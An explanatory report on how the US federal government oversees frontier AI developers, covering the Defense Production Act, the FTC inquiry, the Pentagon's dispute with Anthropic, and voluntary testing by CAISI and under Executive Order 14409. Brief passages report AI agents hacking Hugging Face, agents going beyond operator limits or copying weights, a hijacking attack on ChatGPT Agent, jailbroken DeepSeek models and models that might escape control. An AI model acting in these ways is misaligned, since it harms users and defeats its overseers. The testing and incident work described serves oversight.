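# How the US Federal Government Regulates Frontier AI, and How Its Staff Shape the Decisions

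## Frontier AI, the federal government and how federal rules are made

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models answer questions, write software, analyse images and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few companies can train one, because training takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money. Most of the leading companies are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory, based in London), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. People who work on AI policy often argue that the US federal government therefore has more influence over the technology than any other body, and that fairly junior government staff decide much of how it uses that influence.

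### Models, developers and compute

Engineers train a model by running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing work this takes, or the capacity to do it. Engineers measure training compute in operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and legislators have used the same measure to distinguish frontier models from others. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives that July, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, is designed to produce general outputs and can adapt to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement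 learning.

A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand such chips, running nonstop at full speed, would take about twelve days. A California statute, which CounselStack reproduces, has the same threshold.

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the White House has chosen a different test. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, has the Director of the National Security Agency decide which systems are "covered frontier models" based on a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. The two tests could therefore cover different models. A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate a model's compute before training begins, but better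 methods let later developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let an official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to act if smaller training runs began to produce dangerous models.

A developer is the company that trains the model. If a hospital builds an appointment assistant on OpenAI's model, the hospital deploys AI and its patients use it, but OpenAI is the developer. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" more narrowly, as a developer making a frontier model available to outsiders, except when this is mainly for development or testing. Under that definition, a company that keeps a frontier model for its own engineers has not deployed it.

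The supply chain for the chips spans several countries. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips on the market. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, printing the circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors. The finished chips go into data centres in many countries, and developers can use them remotely without owning them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers have rented computing power on restricted chips through overseas data centres.

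### Who acts in Washington

Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, passes statutes and sets budgets. Its committees do most of the work on bills. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from a non-profit that advises people on careers with large social effects, describes the Senate Commerce Committee as particularly active on AI and the House Energy and Commerce Committee as responsible for commercial regulation of AI. The Appropriations Committees matter more than people expect, according to the guide, because they control agency budgets.

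The President signs or vetoes bills and directs the executive branch. In the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises him on AI, the National Security Council coordinates the agencies on security questions, and the Office of Management and Budget oversees agencies' spending and regulations. The agencies apply the law to companies. The Commerce Department has the largest role in AI. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most export controls, its National Institute of Standards and Technology develops technical standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. The departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies have smaller roles. Federal courts decide whether an agency had the power it claimed and whether a company broke a rule.

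Jurisdiction is a government's power to make rules for someone, judge their conduct and enforce the result, while statutory authority is the power that an act of Congress grants to an agency or the President. A company in San Francisco is under US jurisdiction whatever it makes, but an agency can order it to delay a new model only if a statute authorizes such an order.

### Six instruments

Newspapers tend to use "rule" and "policy" loosely for six federal instruments, which differ in who issues them and who has to obey them.

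| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over his veto | Binds everyone within its terms, agencies included |
| Regulation | An agency, under a statute | Binds companies and individuals as law |
| Interim final rule | An agency, under a statute | Same as a regulation, but takes effect before the agency has answered public comments |
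| Executive order | The President | Binds officials of the executive branch |
| Guidance | An agency | Binds no company; explains how the agency reads the law or what it recommends |
| Voluntary agreement | Companies and officials together | As a rule, no court will enforce it |

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* pages define an executive order as a directive from the President requiring officials in the executive branch to take or stop some action. An order can bind a private company only where a statute or the Constitution already gives the President power over that company. President Joe Biden's 2023 AI order, for instance, relied on an older statute to require companies to report large training runs. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, required several agencies to design, within 60 days, a framework through which developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days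 before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary for developers, and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Orders are also easy to undo. A new President can revoke one with a signature, whereas an agency usually has to go through rulemaking again to withdraw a regulation, and only Congress can repeal a statute.

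Interim final rules let agencies act quickly. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, lets an agency skip the advance round of public comments when it has good cause, and Congress has exempted export controls from that round altogether. BIS can therefore move quickly. Lau and colleagues note that the Commerce Department used an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address the rental of restricted chips overseas. Guidance is weaker because a company can ignore it without breaking the law, but it shows companies where the agency is likely to look for violations.

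### From statute to enforcement

The FRONTIER Act is only a bill, but it covers every stage of an AI regulation, from granting the power to regulate to imposing fines. If Congress enacted it, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for "frontier AI frameworks", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. These frameworks are a developer's written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

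The Under Secretary's staff would draft a proposal and other offices would clear it. The department would then publish the text in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, and name the statute that authorised the rule. Anyone could comment in writing, including developers, rival companies, state governments and private citizens. The department would have to consider the relevant comments, revise the text where it saw reason to, and publish a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. A final rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. The bill requires this procedure by citing section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act. Many agencies take well over a year to complete it, so 180 days is a tight deadline.

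A company that objected to the rule could sue. A court can set a regulation aside if the agency went beyond the statute, left out a required step or failed to give a reasoned explanation. If the rule survived, large developers would have to publish a framework that met its requirements within a year of enactment, about six months after the Under Secretary's deadline for the rule, and then follow it. Large developers are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. The US Attorney General, and any state attorney general who had opted in, could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per day for a violation.

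### The political setting

Biden's order of October 2023 was the first broad federal attempt to oversee frontier developers. Trump revoked it in January 2025. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) says that a July 2025 action plan called for removing burdensome regulations.

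Pressure for rules grew during 2026, partly because AI agents had been involved in several breaches of computer systems. In response, the administration reached a voluntary accord with the largest companies in the autumn and set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Eastern Eye describes as a coordinating body, not a conventional regulator.

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They flipped nine Senate seats and will hold the chamber by 56 seats to 44 from January 2027, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). Lau and colleagues put the House count on 1 December at 259 to 173 at least. AI had some part in the result. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

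Neither majority is large enough to pass laws alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all vote. Any AI statute before 2029 will therefore need Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature. Bills that haven't passed also lapse when the old Congress ends. Trahan was already reworking the FRONTIER Act in November, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

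### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, leaves earlier regulations, orders and contracts unchanged. "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning that the U.S. Code's *Definitions* gives artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The term therefore includes simple systems such as spam filters.

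Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean nearly the opposite, a hypothetical system far more capable than people. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, ties the term to abilities such as speeding up AI research or continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. Trump's order asked his science adviser to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days, but only Congress can enact one. Statutes and most writing outside the executive branch still use "AI", as do the sections that follow.

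### The argument in four premises

The case for the importance of federal staff has four premises:

1. The leading developers and key parts of the chip supply chain fall under US law.
2. That law lets Washington change what they do, or could soon be made to.
3. Such changes alter AI development worldwide.
4. Staff settle much of the content of federal decisions by advising, drafting and carrying them out.

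"Staff" here means the people who work for a principal, the person with the formal power to decide, such as a senator, a cabinet secretary or the President. They include congressional aides, White House staff, career civil servants and junior political appointees. If all four premises hold, a fairly junior person in the right federal office can affect how AI develops across the world. The first three premises are about the government's power and the fourth is about who exercises it, so someone could accept the first three and still doubt that an aide has much influence.

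80,000 Hours makes nearly all of this argument in one paragraph. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and parts of the chip supply chain are under federal jurisdiction, and it expects federal decisions about frontier AI to shape the technology's "global trajectory". It adds that because decision makers often defer to agency employees and congressional staff, "even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference". It only implies the second premise, by describing the federal government as probably the most consequential regulator of AI in the world.

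Career guides have made versions of this argument for years. The same organisation's *Working in US AI policy* (2019) urged a significant number of people to build expertise for such work because of the potentially catastrophic risks of AI. Another guide, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, expects the federal government to be the most significant player in the field for the foreseeable future because of its global influence and its jurisdiction over much of the industry. BlueDot Impact's *US AI policy careers* directs readers towards developing, advocating for or implementing federal policy.

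80,000 Hours sees a reason to work inside the government because implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas, but it also warns that a person there can do harm and that a bad policy is hard to reverse. It generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion to a senior role usually takes a long time. It considers political appointments more influential, although they depend on which party holds the White House.

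## What the federal government can already order an AI developer to do

The leading American developers have their offices, executives, bank accounts and many of their data centres in the United States, so federal courts can fine them and enforce orders against them. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is in California. Jurisdiction over developers is therefore fairly clear, but it is much less clear which orders officials may give them, because that depends on constitutional power, statutory authority and political will, which people often confuse.

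Congress has ample constitutional power to regulate AI developers. The Commerce Clause lets it regulate trade among the states and with foreign countries, and since the 1940s the Supreme Court has read the clause to cover almost any economic activity that, added up across the country, substantially affects that trade. Developers buy chips made in Taiwan and sell access to their models in every state, so Congress could almost certainly require a licence for large training runs.

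The President has no general power to give AI developers orders. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. Congress has not yet passed a statute for frontier AI developers, so officials who want to give a developer an order have to rely on older laws about war production, consumer protection, foreign emergencies, exports and government purchasing.

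The government's willingness to use its powers can change even when the law doesn't. The Trump administration mostly left AI companies alone, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. But in February 2026, the Defense Secretary threatened to use a Korean War-era statute against an AI developer. That September, Trump promised to "only encourage AI" but added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to".

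### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 so that the President could direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how the Act's powers apply to AI. Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Title VII of the act lets the government demand information from companies, and BIS uses it to survey whole industries. Newsroom America lists a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities that BIS and the Pentagon announced in November 2026.

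Biden's 2023 order applied the same title to AI developers. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The White House said in January 2024 that the department had begun to compel these reports. That September, BIS proposed a regulation to make them quarterly, but it never issued a final version. The reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The statute still authorized such a requirement, so a later President could have restored it without asking Congress.

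Title I is much more coercive. It lets the President require a company to fill a government order before any other. Defence agencies regularly use this power, including for software, and Rozenshtein considers it well established that they could use it to get priority for an existing AI model. The President can also force companies to accept contracts and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he sets. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

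Presidents have otherwise barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so courts have said little about its limits. The main uncertainty is whether officials can demand a product that a company does not make. Rozenshtein reports that agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency think they can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, finds no clear basis for this in the text. The regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

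Most of the act is also temporary. It has always needed periodic renewal, and the last full defence bill extended it only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The text of a stopgap funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved the date to 11 December, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September. If the enacted version kept that clause, the information power and the Title I powers will lapse on 11 December unless Congress renews them.

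### The FTC Act and the inquiry of 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 statute against deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, such as how thoroughly a company tested its model. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can compel documents and testimony before accusing a company of anything.

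The FTC has sought information from AI developers for several years. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking how the company handled personal data and developed its models. In 2024 it looked into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

The current inquiry is broader. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A person with knowledge of the inquiry told the New York Times that it would probably examine harm to consumers from rogue AI systems, and that the FTC planned to send formal demands for information and seek testimony from top executives.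 The same person said the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it did not say whether it had found any violation. It may struggle to prove injury to consumers, since the best-known victim is another technology company.

The FTC mostly acts after something has gone wrong. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties. For a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, however, the agency usually obtains an order, and it can seek fines only if the company breaks that order. The orders themselves can be severe; in 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. The agency has never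 ordered a frontier developer to delete a model, and it has no power to approve models before their release.

### Foreign threats and exports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Presidents use the act mainly for sanctions. In 2023 Biden used it to restrict American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI.

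No President seems to have used IEEPA to stop an American company from training a model at home, and doing so would be difficult because the act requires a foreign threat. The act also exempts informational materials from its import and export controls. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and a developer would probably argue that the exemption covers a model's outputs and perhaps its weights.

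Export law also does not let the government stop a developer from training a model inside the United States. BIS can require a licence before a company sends controlled software or technology abroad, or shares it with a foreign national in the United States, and for a few months in 2025 it had such a rule for the weights of the most advanced models. A rule like this could stop a developer from copying a model to a foreign data centre. It could also keep many of the developer's researchers away from the weights, because a large share of them are foreign nationals, but the remaining staff could still train the model.

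### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has more freedom as a customer. It can choose what it buys and on what terms, and a developer can decline the contract. Two procurement statutes also let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it considers a security risk, both from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. In 2026 the Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic.

By March 2025, the Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models under a usage policy for government customers. According to Anthropic's petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

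On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA). Rozenshtein notes that the two threats contradict each other, since a DPA order would imply that Claude was essential to national defence.

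Whether the DPA threat was lawful depended on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Rozenshtein thinks the DPA's broad allocation language slightly favours that view. Anthropic could answer that it sells no such product. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, the demand would look much more like an order for a new product. A magistrate judge in New York refused a comparable request in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock an iPhone, although the statute in that case was weaker than the DPA.

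No court had to decide, because Amodei refused and the administration turned to the other threat. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from all business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Formal notices under the two procurement statutes followed on 4 March. The government's lawyers later described a narrower ban, telling the court that under one of the two designations contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

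Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. She called the government's record of reasons "slim" and found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

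The difference lies partly in the statutes. Section 3252 covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The appeals court considered section 4713 of title 41, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and said the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

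The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but not out of the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by early December.

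The Pentagon did not get what it had asked Anthropic for, but it did impose a cost on the company. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that Anthropic showed evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Rozenshtein wrote in February that the other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had also accepted them for classified work.

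### How judges test an order

For forty years, judges usually accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consider the agency's view, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. The Commerce Department could therefore no longer defend a new use of the DPA just by showing that its reading was reasonable. The government can still win when judges interpret a statute independently. In the Anthropic case, the majority decided for itself that "manipulate" can mean "arrange, operate, or control", and ruled for the Pentagon.

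Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine by that name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plants. Courts would very likely apply it if an agency claimed that an old statute lets officials decide who may train frontier models.

The closest recent parallel is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling on the tariffs Trump imposed under IEEPA, which lets the President "regulate" imports during an emergency. Six justices held that this word does not include a power to tax. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The ruling leaves in place IEEPA's express powers to block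 and prohibit transactions, so it is a bigger problem for a President who wants to base an AI licensing system on the word "regulate" than for one who freezes a particular deal with a foreign buyer.

The First Amendment limits even orders that a statute clearly allows. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. Courts have not settled whether a developer's training choices are editorial choices. If they are, an order to retrain a model could force the company to express values it rejects. An order to pause training because of a physical or cyber danger would be easier to defend, as long as officials were not really acting because of something the company had said.

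### A training run that starts tomorrow

No current statute clearly authorizes the federal government to order a company not to start a training run, even if officials who tested the company's previous model believe the next one could escape its control. The FRONTIER Act, if enacted, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development in an emergency, as Crowell & Moring note.

The FTC can ask a judge to block a practice that is about to break the law. To stop a company from training a model in its own data centre, the FTC would have to persuade the judge that the training is likely to injure consumers, before any injury has occurred. An export rule would affect only transfers and foreign staff. The government could cancel its contracts with the company, but the company could still start the training.

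Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the President could allocate the company's chips to defence work, which would leave the company nothing to train on. This fits the statute better than a simple ban on training would, because the text covers "facilities" and "services" and the military does need computing capacity. The order would work only if the military had a real use for the chips. If internal emails showed that officials mainly wanted to stop the company from training, a judge would probably treat the order as a ban.

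IEEPA would be just as quick, because the President could declare an emergency and block the company's dealings with foreign investors or suppliers within hours. But the law requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and this danger would come from an American company working in the United States. Evidence that a foreign government was about to steal the weights would strengthen the case, though more for an order to secure the weights than for an order to stop training.

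Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to comply under protest, since violating a DPA order is a crime, and to immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. The judge would consider whether the company was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, how that harm compared with the risk to others, and what the public interest required. Under current law, the company would have the better argument about whether the statute authorizes the order.

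A developer that challenges an order in court might still lose the early rulings. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend the Anthropic designation while the case went on. It compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during a war. The designation stayed in force for more than five months before the court ruled on it. An order of doubtful legality could delay a training run for as long if judges took the danger from the model as seriously as they took the war. It is uncertain whether they would, because the danger from a model that has not been trained yet is a prediction.

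Officials would therefore probably begin by phoning the chief executive. They could mention the government's contracts, the FTC inquiry and the DPA without formally using any of them. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's observation that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage." Such pressure works best on a company that already has doubts about its own run or depends heavily on federal business. It can fail, as Anthropic's refusal in February shows.

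### Should officials read old statutes broadly?

Supporters of broad readings can point out that Congress often chose wide language on purpose because it could not foresee every emergency. The DPA lets the President direct parts of the economy, so a judge who enforces it broadly is arguably doing what Congress asked. A dangerous model could also arrive before Congress passes a new law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in his dissent in the tariff case that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Government lawyers defending an order to an AI developer would probably make a similar argument about national security.

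The argument against reading the Defense Production Act (DPA) broadly is that every later official can use the same reading. Republicans called Biden's reporting duty an overreach, and then a Republican administration threatened to use a far stronger part of the act. Rozenshtein observes that Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that Congress had not passed the act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies".

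Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilisation into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* describes a recent example that has little to do with war production, a $150 million plan to increase fuel output, which experts doubted would lower prices.

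The objections are much weaker for reporting requirements than for bans. Reporting training runs costs a developer little, and the DPA expressly authorizes the government to collect information. An order to stop or redesign a model could cost billions of dollars and would rest on language that Congress wrote with steel and copper in mind. Congress may also narrow the act. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026 would let the President control the general civilian distribution of a material for only one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days.

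## Voluntary commitments and federal testing of AI models

No current statute clearly lets officials stop a training run, so federal oversight of frontier models depends mostly on voluntary commitments. These are promises that companies have no legal duty to make and can usually withdraw without breaking the law.

In a contract, unlike a voluntary commitment, each side gives something in exchange, and a court can award damages if one of them fails to perform. A licence condition applies to a company that needs official permission for an activity, and the authority can withdraw permission if the company breaks the condition. A regulation binds every company it covers, including those that never agreed to it. If OpenAI announces that outsiders will test its next model, nobody can sue simply to make the test happen. But if it promises the test in a contract with the Pentagon and doesn't carry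 it out, the Pentagon can end the contract or claim damages.

### What can hold a company to its promise

Publicity gets companies to keep their promises when the promises are specific and outsiders can see whether they have been kept. In 2023, Biden's White House collected promises from leading AI companies on matters such as testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The companies averaged about half of the available points, and 11 scored zero on protecting their model weights. A company with a low score may have kept its promise without telling anyone, but in that case publicity could not have been the reason it did so.

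Officials gain more leverage from government contracts because they can prefer suppliers that cooperate. The threat of legislation can also persuade companies to accept voluntary limits in the hope of avoiding stricter legal ones. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), published two days after the November 2026 elections, reports such a call from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition. The threat is weaker than the election result suggests, since Trump could veto a bill and, according to El Cronista, has ruled out federal AI regulation.

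A company can also be liable for a false promise. If it says that independent auditors check its models and they do not, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. Deception would be easier to prove for a specific claim, such as "an outside firm tested this model", than for a vague one, such as "our controls are robust". It is also much harder to accuse a company of deception if it openly withdraws a promise before breaking it.

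### CAISI and its agreements

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Trump's Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. After Trump's order on terminology, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about it use the older name.

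The department set up the center under NIST's general powers to do research and develop standards. Those powers do not let CAISI demand a model from a developer or delay a release, so it depends on agreements. In August 2024 it signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes their central term, access to "major new models from each company prior to and following their public release". The report adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

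The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release in December 2024. To measure its hacking ability, the American testers used 40 exercises from Cybench, a public collection of problems in which the solver has to break into a system or code to find a hidden piece of text. According to the institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), o1 solved 45% of them, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. It solved three cryptography exercises that none of the other models had solved. The testers had limited time and called the findings preliminary. OpenAI released the model on 5 December, and the institutes published their results on 18 December.

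Testing can still change a product when the developer wants it to. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. A company has good reason to welcome this kind of finding, because the flaw takes little work to fix and would embarrass the company. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would be much harder to accept, and CAISI could do little if the developer disagreed.

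CAISI can test a model without the developer's agreement if the model's weights are public, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

### CAISI in late 2026

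The center had lost much of its capacity by the autumn. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director held the job for only days after being hired in April, the replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Other employees have left too. The center stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

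Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that industry dislikes. Others think that closer contact with the President could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, since a finding may reach the President sooner but never be published.

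On 16 October, CAISI released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes their central term, "control incident", as a case where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions does not count, because someone instructed it. Under the practices, developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in security settings, and should especially restrict agents' ability to copy model weights. The practices also recommend notifying the government of incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but a developer can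 decline.

### Testing before release under Executive Order 14409

Trump's June 2026 order created a separate route for testing, with a voluntary 30-day access period. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the process mandatory. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), a later draft allowed 90 days for review, but Trump called off the signing in May because he feared that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. The White House had become interested in testing partly because of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited its release.

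The order moves the main decisions from CAISI to the NSA. The Federal Register text gives NIST only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI. The order does not make approval mandatory, but *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm analysis, argues that the administration seems to want voluntary participation to have a similar effect. This is plausible for companies that sell to the government or want its goodwill, but a developer that needs neither could release its model without participating.

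The framework that puts the order into practice is secret. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about it on 4 August, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy that they could not see it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had still not released the text.

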